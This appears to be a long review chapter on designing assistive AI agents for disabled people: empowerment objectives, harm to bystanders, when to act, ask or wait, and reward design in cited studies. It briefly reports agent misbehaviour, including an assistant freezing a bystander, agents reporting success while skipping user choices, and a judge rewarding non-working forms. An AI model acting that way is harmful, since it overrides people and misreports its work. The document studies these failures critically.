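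This again requires someone to write a list of goals, although a wrong entry does less harm when the agent isn't relying on a single goal. A list from a rehabilitation clinic might include dressing and eating but not lighting candles. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of these measures is safe to maximise by itself. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. A robotic arm could fetch the cup when there is good evidence that the person wants it, and otherwise clear a path to everything on the table.

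### When more options mean more work

An agent that gives a person more options still leaves them to act on those options. Choosing takes effort too, especially for someone who operates a screen with a single switch. A highlight moves through the items one at a time, and the user presses the switch when it reaches the one they want. If each item is equally likely, this takes 1.5 steps on average in a list of two and 4.5 steps in a list of eight. Going from two items to eight therefore raises empowerment from 1 bit to 3 but also triples the average wait.

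A designer can limit this by counting only outcomes the user can reach in a short time. If the limit is four steps, items after the fourth add nothing to the score. But the agent still has no reason to list the cup ahead of an object the user never asks for, because all outcomes count equally toward empowerment. To order the list well, the agent needs some knowledge of what the user wants.

A user also doesn't have to use every option they have. Someone who has arranged to be brought water every hour can still refuse it, and doesn't have to make the same decision all day. The calculation includes this ability to refuse only if "stop" works and the user can say it in time.

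### The other people in the room

Helping one person can reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it by comparing a bystander's effective empowerment when a trained assistant is present with the same figure when the assistant acts at random:

disempowerment = empowerment with random assistant − empowerment with trained assistant

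The simulations placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. The assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment across 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
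| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%, so most of these figures don't show that harm is the usual result. The exception is the figure for the goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander, which it did repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. In other cases, one assistant occupied the bystander's goal, and another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

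In a home, either the disabled person or the carer can be the bystander. A robot arm that works for the disabled person might leave a tray across the only route to the kitchen, which doesn't affect its user but delays the carer. If the carer is the user, the arm might put the pill box on a high shelf to keep the table clear. The carer can still reach it, but the disabled person can't and so has lost an option. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues give a similar example of a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way. The equivalent of freezing would be a robot that locks a patient's wheelchair while the nurse works.

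The researchers tried a joint objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Across 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Users earned significantly less reward.

An agent that gives two people's options equal weight can still treat one of them unfairly. Suppose a disabled person can reach 4 places (2 bits) and a carer can reach 16 (4 bits). If an arrangement cuts the disabled person's places to 2 (1 bit) and raises the carer's to 64 (6 bits), the total rises from 6 bits to 7, so the agent would choose it. A designer could instead forbid any change that reduces the disabled person's control over their own body, medicine or movement, and divide the remaining options between the two people.

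When both a disabled person and their carer tell the agent what they want, it may misjudge their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns several people's preferences from their actions and tries to maximise their total benefit. Each person may have a reason to mislead the robot, but to do so they have to choose something they like less. Acting also takes the disabled person more physical effort than the carer. If the robot treats repeated demonstrations as a sign of strong preference, a carer who can give ten in the time the disabled person takes to give one may appear to have the stronger preference.

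## When should an agent act, ask or wait?

An agent that has estimated what a person wants still has to decide whether to act, ask first or wait. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to make this choice in software where either the user or the system can take the next step. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked whether to open it or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

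### What each option is worth

After two pushes to the left in the earlier example, the agent estimated a 75.4% probability that the user wanted the cup. Suppose bringing the right object scores 10 points, bringing the wrong one scores −20 and waiting scores 0. Asking a question subtracts 2 points because the user has to answer it, and the arm then brings the right object.

Acting: 0.754 × 10 − 0.246 × 20 ≈ 2.6

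Asking: 10 − 2 = 8

The agent should therefore ask. If its best guess is right with probability p, acting is worth 30p − 20, which is more than 8 only when p is above about 93%.

Deducting two points for a question may be fair when the user can simply say "cup". For someone who spells out words with a single switch, the deduction might be 8. Asking is then worth only 2, the threshold falls to about 73%, and the agent acts on the same guess it would have checked with the other user. The agent has to count the burden of answering, or it would exhaust people with questions. But it then asks the fewest questions of the people who find answering hardest, even when a quarter of its guesses are wrong.

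A designer could use better sensors to improve the guess. At 90% accuracy, acting would be worth 7, but one delivery in ten would still be wrong and the user would not have made the choice. If the user could instead select the cup or the pill box with a single press, the effort of answering might again subtract 2. Asking would then be worth 8, and the user would decide every time. But if the system misread one answer in ten, asking would be worth only 5.

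Horvitz's method also covers the possibility that the user wants no help. Suppose bringing water unprompted is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if not. If asking first reduces the value by 2 whatever the answer, the agent should wait when the probability that the user wants water is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 90%, and act when it is higher. If asking reduces the value by 8, it is never the best option, so the agent should wait below 67% and act above that.

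These values change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let users set the values themselves, or just the two thresholds. It also delayed its offers, because Horvitz found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer. If nobody answered its question, LookOut apologised and withdrew. That is a sensible default, but someone who takes ten seconds to reach a switch needs the question to stay open longer.

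### Looking beyond the next step

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) points out that Horvitz's rule counts only immediate gains and losses. In the cup example, the rule values waiting at 0, but waiting gives the user time to push the joystick again. Another push to the left would raise the agent's estimate to 84%, and a push to the right would lower it to 60%. If the agent acts after a left push and holds still after a right one, waiting is worth 3.3 on average, minus the effort of the push, compared with 2.6 for acting at once.

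Asking can also help later. Suppose the burden of answering is 8, but the answer also applies tomorrow evening. Asking is then worth 12 over the two evenings, while guessing on both is worth about 5. This holds only if the user still wants the same thing tomorrow.

Gori and colleagues model assistance as a series of turns between two decision-makers, each with incomplete information. The best assistant is the one whose policy earns the user the highest total reward. Modelling the user as a decision-maker shows that a poor assistant can look good in an evaluation because its user has learnt to work around it. Solving the full model is computationally infeasible, so designers simplify it, for instance by assuming they already know how the user behaves. Hindsight optimization and assistance games are two such simplifications.

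The model also allows the assistant's reward to differ from the user's. Gori and colleagues suggest that an assistant might compensate for a user's tendency to favour short-term gains. An agent with that aim could bring pills that the user had chosen to skip. Unless the user had asked for this kind of help, this would conflict with their right to take risks.

### Learning when to stay silent

With RL, an agent can learn from experience when to act, ask or wait, so nobody has to work out the thresholds for every situation. The designer includes staying silent among the agent's actions and sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. In *PACT* (2026), a robot chooses whether to ask. It gets a reward of 1 for correctly going ahead without asking, and −1 for going ahead when it should have asked. If it asks, it gets 1 − c when the question was needed and −c when it wasn't, where c is the penalty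 for asking. If q is the probability that a question is needed, the expected reward is q − c for asking and 1 − 2q for not asking. The robot should therefore ask when q is above (1 + c)/3, which is 40% if c is 0.2 and 60% if c is 0.8.

Rewarding silence risks teaching a robot never to ask. If a question is needed at only one moment in twenty, a robot that never asks earns 18 points out of a possible 19.8 (with c at 0.2). The accident-warning task in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) avoids this by giving no separate reward for silence. It still subtracts 0.2 for each output that doesn't match a correct warning. The opposite mistake is to reward timely answers without counting how many the agent gives. Liang, Homsi and Datta (2026), in *SHUSH*, found that such a reward encouraged a video assistant to speak unnecessarily and repeat itself. They propose a reward that penalises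 both false and missed responses.

Penalizing an agent for wrong interruptions can also suppress useful ones. *Pulse* (2026) describes an agent that can interrupt a task when the next action conflicts with what it remembers about the user. With no penalty for wrong interruptions, the agent interrupted 557 times, and 68.4% of those interruptions resolved a real conflict. With a 1-point penalty, it interrupted 346 times, and 81.2% were right. Wrong interruptions fell from about 176 to 65, but useful ones also fell, from about 381 to 281. Overall task scores still rose slightly. The penalty discourages mistakes such as interrupting because the user usually keeps notes in one program, when the user has asked for this note in another.

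*When2Speak* (2026), which trained models to join group conversations, found the opposite trade-off. RL cut the share of missed opportunities to speak from 52% to about 20% but raised the rate of false interruptions from 4% to about 21%. If an agent should speak at 10 moments out of 100, RL would add about three useful contributions and 15 interruptions.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used RL to teach an agent which questions are worth a user's effort. The researchers took precisely worded programming and web-research tasks and had a language model make them vague. Another language model played a user who knew the missing details and had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as not wanting any questions.

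The reward added scores for task success, the effort of answering questions and respect for the user's preference. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that took work to answer, such as inspecting code. It made eight attempts at each task, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely. The table shows results out of 100 for finding the parts of a program that needed changing.

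| Reward used in training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task, preference and effort | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training only for task success made the agent worse at following preferences and no better at saving users effort. With the full reward, it learnt to ask at least one question in every vague programming task, up from half, while still rarely asking when the request was precise. Without the penalty for user effort, it asked more and more questions that users could not answer or had to research.

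Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent, the untrained model or OpenAI's GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and people judged the number of questions about right 79% of the time. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it asked more high-effort questions than the others, and some people complained that its questions were excessive or generic. The simulated users evidently did not accurately reflect what real people find difficult.

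That gap would probably be wider for many disabled people, and the study reports no disabled participants. The reward treats a question as easy if the user already knows the answer, and it gives the same bonus for five easy questions as for one. For someone who types with a single switch, most of the effort is in giving the answer. An agent for that person would need a penalty for every question, based on the time and movement it takes them to reply.

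People's reactions can also serve as feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model first judges whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the assistant's work, and only then scores it from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The first step matters because someone who doesn't reply may be tired rather than satisfied.

A learnt policy can be hard for its user to adjust. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the decision to intervene separate from the model that writes the response, so that people can tune and audit that decision. This could give users of language-model agents the kind of control that LookOut's users had over their thresholds.

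### Pausing at a choice

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people often cannot tell which options a computer-use agent has skipped. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which four BLV people used such an agent for a week on everyday web tasks. Of the 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out, it reported success on 182, nearly a third, without determining what the user preferred. In 107 of these cases, the request left out something important, such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted the request. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. Interviews about a sample of tasks indicated that participants had not known there was a choice 95% of the time.

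The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. At each step, it checks whether several options match the request or the request is incomplete. If so, it first gathers any information the user still needs to decide, for example by sorting the products by price and reading their ratings. It then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. Morae relies on prompts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and was not trained by RL.

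Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae caught 69.8% of the necessary pauses, and 59.7% of the pauses it made were correct. Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, caught 59.1%, and 58.7% of its pauses were correct. GPT-4o caught only 18.6% when told to pause whenever a preference was unclear. A method that checked for ambiguity at every step, without Morae's planning, caught 57.9%, but two thirds of its pauses were wrong or too early. Morae's caution also meant that it completed fewer of the tasks that needed no pause than Operator did.

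Ten other BLV people, aged 28 to 55, then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent the researchers had built Morae on. The tasks involved a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor. The table gives averages.

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task (seconds) | 56 | 87 | 129 |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
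| Usefulness (out of 7) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Participants also made more varied choices with Morae and rated their control over those choices higher. All ten preferred it, even though it took longer. Besides pausing, Morae gave audio feedback on each action, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser that a screen reader could not read. The study therefore gives good evidence for the whole design, but doesn't show how much the pauses contributed. One participant was comfortable letting the agent carry on by itself and suggested that users should be able to set how often it pauses.

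### Speaking up about what the camera shows

Morae chooses when to pause during a task the user has requested. Some help depends on noticing something the user cannot. For *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman, whom they call Laura, looking for a stain on her blanket. She first used ChatGPT's voice mode with her phone camera, then called a sighted volunteer through the app Be My Eyes.

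Laura used ChatGPT to look for a stain. It told her that the area looked clean and that she was "good to go", but gave no advice on where to point the camera. After each answer, she had to move the phone, clear clothes out of the way, ask again and hold the phone still, and she did not find the stain.

The volunteer couldn't see a stain at first either, but she took the initiative. She responded when Laura's hand came into view, then asked her to back up. She had Laura touch the camera and place her hand on the bed directly beneath it, so both knew where the camera was pointing. She then told Laura to move her hand to the right and said "right there" when it reached the spot. Laura felt the place, and the volunteer confirmed it.

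Rudaz and colleagues identify four things the voice agent failed to do. It did not establish a reference point that Laura could feel and the agent could see. It did not tell her how to improve its view, or use what she said about what she was touching. It also did not change what it was saying as she moved or new things came into view. The agent started speaking only after Laura spoke, so nothing the camera showed could prompt it.

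The comparison shows in detail what useful initiative looks like, but it covers only one person and two short episodes, so it cannot show how often voice agents fail. Laura had also already searched with ChatGPT before she called the volunteer. Rudaz and colleagues also ask how much initiative an agent should take. An agent that comments on a room decides what deserves attention, and a blind person has fewer ways to check its description. They raise the possibility of limiting unprompted speech to certain cues, such as the user's gestures, except when there is a danger such as an approaching car.

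An agent that offers help at any time has to keep sensing, which drains the battery of wearable devices. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses smart glasses and a phone, addresses this by varying how often the camera takes pictures. Motion, location and sound sensors run all the time, but the camera takes a picture once a minute by default, and every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or bus stop. A vision-language model then decides whether to help or stay silent, and its decision also affects how often the camera is used.

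Before showing a message, ProAgent checks whether the view has stayed steady, which suggests that the wearer is interested in something and isn't just walking past. It also suppresses messages that resemble recent ones. Without these checks, it showed nearly twice as many reminders, with almost no change in overall accuracy score. However, the steadiness check could fail for someone with a head tremor, and a blind person may not face the thing they want to know about.

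Twenty people with an average age of 24.3 recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have accepted help. ProAgent timed its help more accurately than the other systems tested. Three quarters of the participants found its suggestions unobtrusive, and the rest were neutral. Participants preferred concrete information, such as a bus arrival time, to a general offer of help. A general offer interrupts the person and leaves them to work out what to ask for.

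ProAgent can also learn from spoken feedback. If a user says they don't want bus times at a particular stop, it stores that preference with the location. The researchers report no disabled participants. A message on a display suits people who can glance at it and ignore it, but a blind person would have to listen to the message, perhaps while trying to hear traffic.

### Irreversible actions and approval by habit

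A user can send back the wrong cup but may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted document. Suppose the penalty for a wrong action is 200 points instead of 20. Acting without asking is then better only if the agent is more than 99% certain when the penalty for an answer is 2 points, or more than 96% certain when it is 8. These thresholds are unsafe if the agent's confidence is wrong. After seven pushes from the user with a tremor, the agent was 98% sure which cup the user wanted, when it should have been 80% sure. With the 96% threshold, it would have acted and lost an average of 32 points.

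A fixed rule is safer for such actions because the agent's confidence can't override it. In their field study, Peng and colleagues instructed the agent not to complete high-risk steps, such as checkout or deletion, entirely by itself. They also propose that agents pause more readily for payments than for scrolling. Users should be able to add other protected actions, since taking a pill or sending an angry message may be as hard to reverse as a purchase.

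An agent can often do part of a task safely. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. An arm could move towards the cup and stop before grasping it, or a computer-use agent could fill in a form without submitting it. Suppose the partial movement is worth 6 if the agent has guessed the goal correctly and −4 if it hasn't. At 75.4% certainty, its expected value is about 3.5, which is higher than that of either acting fully or asking a question with a penalty of 8.

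If an agent asks before every action, people may also start to approve requests without considering them. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I bring the cup?" and the user always presses yes. The question subtracts 2 points and prevents no mistakes, so the value of asking falls from 8 to 0.6, which is less than the value of acting without asking. The agent would still have a record of the user agreeing every time.

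PACT limits the number of questions the robot can ask each day. This limits the burden on the user, but the robot could have no questions left when an important choice comes up in the evening. A better approach is to let the user decide in advance which actions the robot must ask about. When it does ask, a choice such as "Cup or pill box?" is harder to approve by reflex than a yes-or-no question such as "Shall I bring the cup?", although people may still habitually choose the first option.

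None of these studies measured whether people begin approving actions out of habit, and Morae's ten participants used it for only one session, which is too short for a habit to form. With participants' consent, researchers could test for this over several weeks by having the agent occasionally propose a harmless but wrong action and recording how often people approve it.

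## How can a reward combine shared standards with individual preferences?

An agent that acts at the right moment still has to do the task well. Some criteria for doing it well are shared standards, meant to hold for all users. For example, if a blind person asks which of two boxes holds the evening pills, the agent should name the correct box. Other criteria are individual preferences, such as whether the answer should also mention the cup beside the box. RL trains an agent on a single number, the reward, so the designer has to decide how to combine shared standards and individual preferences in it.

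### Three ways to build the reward

The simplest way is a weighted sum. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let S be a rating from 0 to 5 of how well the answer suits the user:

reward = w × C + (1 − w) × S/5

Suppose w is 0.4. A friendly, detailed answer that names the wrong box and gets a rating of 5 earns 0.6. A curt "left", which is correct but gets a rating of 1, earns 0.52. Training would therefore favour the wrong answer. Setting w above 0.5 prevents this, because any correct answer then earns more than any wrong one.

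A strict priority order compares answers on the standard first and uses the preference only to break ties. This works well when an answer either meets the standard or doesn't, but many standards come in degrees. A third method, the constraint, sets a minimum for the standard and chooses the answer the person most prefers among those that meet that minimum.

An invented example of a robot arm bringing a cup to a thirsty user shows the difference. The user rates three speeds, and the weighted sum subtracts half a point from each rating for every percentage point of spill risk.

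| Speed | Chance of a spill | User's rating | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1% | 2 | 1.95 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 4 | 3.75 |
| Fast | 2% | 5 | 4.00 |

With the weighted sum, the agent chooses the fast movement. If the designer raises the penalty from half a point to a whole point, the agent chooses the medium one, and few people could say which penalty is right. With a strict priority for safety, the agent always chooses the slow movement, even though the medium one is only slightly riskier and the user likes it twice as much. With a constraint that allows up to 1% risk, it chooses the medium movement.

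For physical safety, the constraint is usually the best of the three. Its limit is a number that users, carers and engineers can debate, and the agent follows the user's preference in everything within that limit. Sometimes no option meets the limit, so the agent also needs a fallback, such as stopping and asking.

A training program can teach an RL agent to stay within a risk limit by raising the penalty for risk while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is well below the limit. This usually controls only the average risk. A robotic arm that spills one delivery in every 100 meets a 1% limit, even if the spilled cup holds hot tea. For dangers like that, a designer can add a hard limit that blocks individual movements, as RT-V2 does for collisions.

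### Correctness first in a visual assistant

In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer BLV people's questions about video from a camera they carry. The questions and videos came from EgoBlind, a collection of first-person recordings by BLV people. EgoBlind's scoring checks whether an answer means the same as a reference answer, but many of the reference answers were of little use to the person asking. For example, one reference answer to "How do I open this suitcase?" was "Just open it."

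The researchers first rewrote these references to meet six criteria: accurate directions, accurate distances, safe and usable advice, no invented details, enough information, and brevity. One language model scored each reference from 0 to 100, and another rewrote those that scored below 85. Four people then checked the results against the videos. The revised suitcase answer explains where to find the zip and how far to pull it.

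They then fine-tuned the models, training them further to produce text like the rewritten answers. They also told the models to give directions or steps when a question's first word was "how" or "where," identifying details when it was "what," and a clear decision when it was anything else. This rule is fast but crude. For example, "Can you tell me where the exit is?" gets the instructions for a yes-or-no decision instead of directions because it starts with "can."

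The last step was RL with the reward

R = 2C + S/5

where C is correctness (0 or 1) and S is quality (0 to 5) on the six criteria. A fluent wrong answer earns at most 1, and a correct one earns at least 2. Li and colleagues describe their aim as a strict priority for correctness. They achieve it with a weighted sum whose weight on correctness is large enough that quality can never reverse the order of a right and a wrong answer.

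That guarantee holds for single answers but not for averages. An assistant that is right 70% of the time with an average quality of 2 earns an average reward of 1.4 for correctness plus 0.4 for quality, or 1.8. One that is right 60% of the time with an average quality of 4 earns 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. A designer who chose between them by average reward would pick the less accurate assistant.

The RL method is a filtered version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same question. The model writes eight answers, and an evaluator gives each one a reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

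The filter removes groups from which the model would learn little. It keeps a group if some of the eight answers are right and others wrong, or if all eight are right and their quality scores differ by at least 2. Suppose all eight are right, and four have a quality score of 3 and four a score of 5. Their rewards are 2.6 and 3.0, with an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The correctness term is the same for all eight and cancels out, so the model learns only about quality.

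If all eight answers are wrong, the filter discards the group. This stops the model from learning to improve only the style of wrong answers, but it also means that the model learns nothing from the hardest questions during RL. Dividing by the spread also gives advantages of +1 and −1 in a group with four right and four wrong answers of equal quality. Differences in style within one group can therefore change the model as much as differences in correctness within another, despite the larger weight on correctness.

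Li and colleagues tested three models on 1,091 questions. The table shows how the performance of the best one, InternVL2.5-8B, changed as they added each part of the method.

| Training | Correct answers | Quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 2.91 |
| Fine-tuned on EgoBlind's answers | 55.6% | 2.92 |
| Fine-tuned on the rewritten answers | 62.9% | 3.07 |
| With the new instructions as well | 66.1% | 3.19 |
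| With RL as well | 67.0% | 3.29 |

The full method beat the researchers' matched baseline, the model in the third row, by 4.1 percentage points. Most of that improvement came from better examples, while RL contributed only 0.9 points, or about ten more correct answers. RL added 0.7 points for the second model and 0.4 for the third, whose quality score did not improve.

Part of that improvement reflects a change in the test. The researchers marked every model against rewritten references, which favours models that learnt from similar ones, and some of the rewriting changed the facts as well as the style. For the question "Is it clear to cross the street now?", the original reference answer was yes, while the new one is no, with a warning about a moving vehicle on the right, which is an important correction but unrelated to preference.

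The same language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the references, supplied the reward and graded the final test. It did not change during training, so any lasting quirk in its judgement would have shaped the reward and also raised the test score. For example, when someone asked whether the way to an escalator was clear, it gave full marks for quality to the answer "No", which was correct but didn't mention the person standing in the way. One word would be enough for some users, but others would want to know whether to wait or walk around.

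Correctness can also be hard to score. On questions about using objects, the untrained model scored 75% and the fully trained one 62%. Li and colleagues attribute this to untrained models sometimes listing several guesses, such as a button and a handle, and getting credit because one was right. If so, the 75% overstates how useful those answers were. Even after training, the best model got a quarter of the safety questions wrong.

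### What eight blind and low-vision people wanted

PAVE's six criteria came from *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), for which eight BLV people answered questions about descriptions meant to help them get around. Seven were men, and seven were between 48 and 55. Six took part in a first round of interviews. Two of those six and the other two participants then completed a second round online with screen readers.

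They agreed on several things. They liked a fixed order, with a short overview before the details. They wanted directions, and distances in metres or steps, and they didn't want vague warnings such as "watch out for cars". They also preferred descriptions that a person had edited, although they didn't know which ones had been edited.

When the researchers added detail to the descriptions, some participants preferred the longer version and others the shorter one. A single quality score cannot represent this difference in preferences. Suppose half the users rate a short answer 5 and a long one 2, and the other half do the reverse, so both answers average 3.5. If everyone rates a medium-length answer 4, an agent trained on the average will give everyone the medium one, although each user could have had an answer they rated 5.

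PAVE makes answers shorter for every user, cutting its best model's average answer from 10.4 to 6.4 tokens (words or parts of words). This saves time for people who listen through a screen reader, but a person who wants more detail has no setting to change. PAVE learnt a description of what blind and low-vision (BLV) people as a group are supposed to want, without learning any individual's preferences.

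The reward also leaves out fear. In interviews, Kim, An and colleagues had asked their BLV participants how afraid a description would leave them. They then collected scores for about 2,100 descriptions from 25 sighted people, who could not answer that question. The researchers replaced it with checks that a sighted person can make from a picture, such as whether a description mentions hazards and contains no invented details. PAVE's criteria follow these checks, so a description can pass all of them and still leave a particular person too frightened to set off.

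Kim, An and colleagues suggest that future evaluations should adapt to the user, for example to whether they travel with a cane or a guide dog. A cane user may want to know about a kerb that a guide dog would stop at. A reward could then use the same standard of correctness for everyone but adapt the quality score to the person.

### Accessibility guidelines as a reward

Accessibility guidelines offer a ready-made shared standard for websites and apps. The best known are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to find 19 kinds of fault in web pages. Five come from WCAG, including buttons smaller than 24 by 24 pixels and forms that mark an error only by turning a box red, without describing it in words.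 The rest include manipulative designs, such as a hidden "cancel" link, and poor layout.

The researchers had a large model generate clean pages and insert known faults, then confirm that each fault was visible. This gave them about 10,000 pages with labels. The small model earned a reward for matching the labels:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a page has two faults and the model reports one of them plus a false alarm, its F1 reward is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Accuracy would have been a poor reward because, on a page that violates two of 15 principles, a model that never reports a fault is 87% accurate but has an F1 of 0.

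Training raised the detector's F1 score from 36% to 84%. When the trained detector reported a fault, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed 24% of the faults. A large model supplied all the labels, and no person checked them. Mehta and colleagues propose using the detector as a reward for agents that write web pages, though they haven't tried it. An agent would lose no reward for faults the detector misses, so training might make those faults more common.

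Even a perfect detector would miss a lot, because Mehta and colleagues excluded anything they could not verify from a single still page, including keyboard navigation and whether people can learn to use the page. Someone who operates a computer with a switch may depend entirely on moving between controls without a mouse. That person could be unable to get out of a menu on a page that scores perfectly on all 19 principles.

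A minimum can also be too low for a particular user. A button 24 pixels wide meets the guideline, but a person with a tremor may need one three times as wide. Another person may prefer small buttons because more of them fit on a magnified screen. The guideline works as a constraint here, and personal settings have to determine the button size within it.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes an agent whose reward included accessibility checks. The agent builds a small form for each request. For a flight booking, the form might show the available flights and ask only for the missing details. This could suit people who find typing hard. In tests limited to tasks where the forms worked, six reviewers needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to finish a task with forms and 3.4 with text.

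At first, a language model supplied the reward by judging each form's code and a text record of its controls. The judge gave high scores to forms that looked plausible but could not submit what the user wanted. The researchers therefore added a Reward Auditor, a second language model that compares the rewards with what happened when a simulated user tried the forms. It looks for patterns in the mismatches, rewrites the scoring rules and tests the new rules on stored forms. After two rounds, a form that failed to appear on the screen earned 0.10 and a nearly empty one 0.15. A form that passed all these checks earned

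0.20 + 0.80 × quality × accessibility

The accessibility factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as more of the labels are too long, have the wrong format or are not linked to their drop-down lists. This reward combines two of the constructions. It uses a strict priority to ensure that a form that appears always scores higher than one that doesn't, but it also allows accessibility to be traded for quality, much as in a weighted sum. A form of perfect quality with every label fault earns 0.60, while one with a quality of 0.45 and no label faults earns 0.56. A drop-down list with no linked label may be as useless to a person using a screen reader as one that never appeared, so a constraint would have been better for that fault.

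With the final reward, RL raised the share of successful sessions from 27.7% to 36.0%. But the simulated user could read the form's code, so it could operate controls that a person might never find. The paper reports no tests with disabled people. The auditing method would suit assistive technology well if it checked whether disabled people completed the task with their own equipment.

### Learning one person's preferences from choices

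Guidelines cannot specify how one person likes to receive a cup. Few people can state such a preference in numbers, but most can watch two movements and choose the one they like better. The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to a reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that a person's taste assigns to two movements, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a user's hidden reward is 2 for a cup that arrives at chest height and 1 for one that arrives at table height. The user then picks chest height 73% of the time. If the rewards were equal, the user would pick each height half the time, and if they differed by 3, the user would pick the height with the higher reward 95% of the time.

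The agent must infer the rewards from the user's choices. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that the user prefers chest height by 1 point or table height by 1 point, and thinks them equally likely. If the user chooses chest height once, the probability that they prefer it rises to 73%, and a second such choice raises it to 88%. If a tremor makes the user press the wrong button one time in five, the correct probabilities are 64% and 76%, so an agent that ignores the tremor is overconfident, as in goal inference.

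In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended this to rankings of several movements. They treated a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. They focused mainly on choosing which movements to show, because the user has to watch them all.

One established approach, information gain, shows the user movements that differ clearly but that the agent currently expects the user to like equally, so that any answer is informative. The movements do not get better as the agent learns what the user likes, so the user sees no sign of progress. Another approach, the optimisation method CMA-ES, draws movements at random from a range around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes that range towards the movements the user ranked highest. The movements improve, but they soon look so similar that people find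 them hard to rank.

Dennler and colleagues combined the two in CMA-ES-IG. It draws many movements from the CMA-ES range, groups similar movements together and shows the user the centre of each group. If the current range for the height of a cup runs from 90 to 120 centimetres, the user might see 95, 105 and 115 instead of 103, 105 and 106. The next range would then be centred closer to the user's favourite height.

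Fourteen university students taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot to make gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG at 5.2 for how well it adapted to them, compared with 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for information gain. They also found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES and liked it best overall.

CMA-ES-IG, the favourite, was not always the most accurate method. In simulations that described each movement with four numbers, as the handover study did, information gain learnt preferences slightly better, while CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32 numbers. Researchers could measure accuracy in the simulations because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, but they did not know the students'. A disabled user might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate result from a method that is less tiring to teach.

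Watching the handovers also takes time. Each lasted nine seconds, so 30 rankings of three would take over 13 minutes to watch. Participants ranked the movements by dragging boxes on a screen, which is hard for many people who would want such an arm. Dennler and colleagues recommend testing the method with people who have motor impairments and with other inputs, such as gaze, speech or a tube the user sips and puffs on.

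The method also combines preferences with standards. It relies on a collection of movements that already do the task successfully in different ways, and it uses the user's rankings only to choose among them. The collection constrains the robot to successful movements, but it also limits what the user can ask for. Every handover in the study took nine seconds, so no ranking could have produced a twelve-second one.

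### Preferred settings and efficient ones

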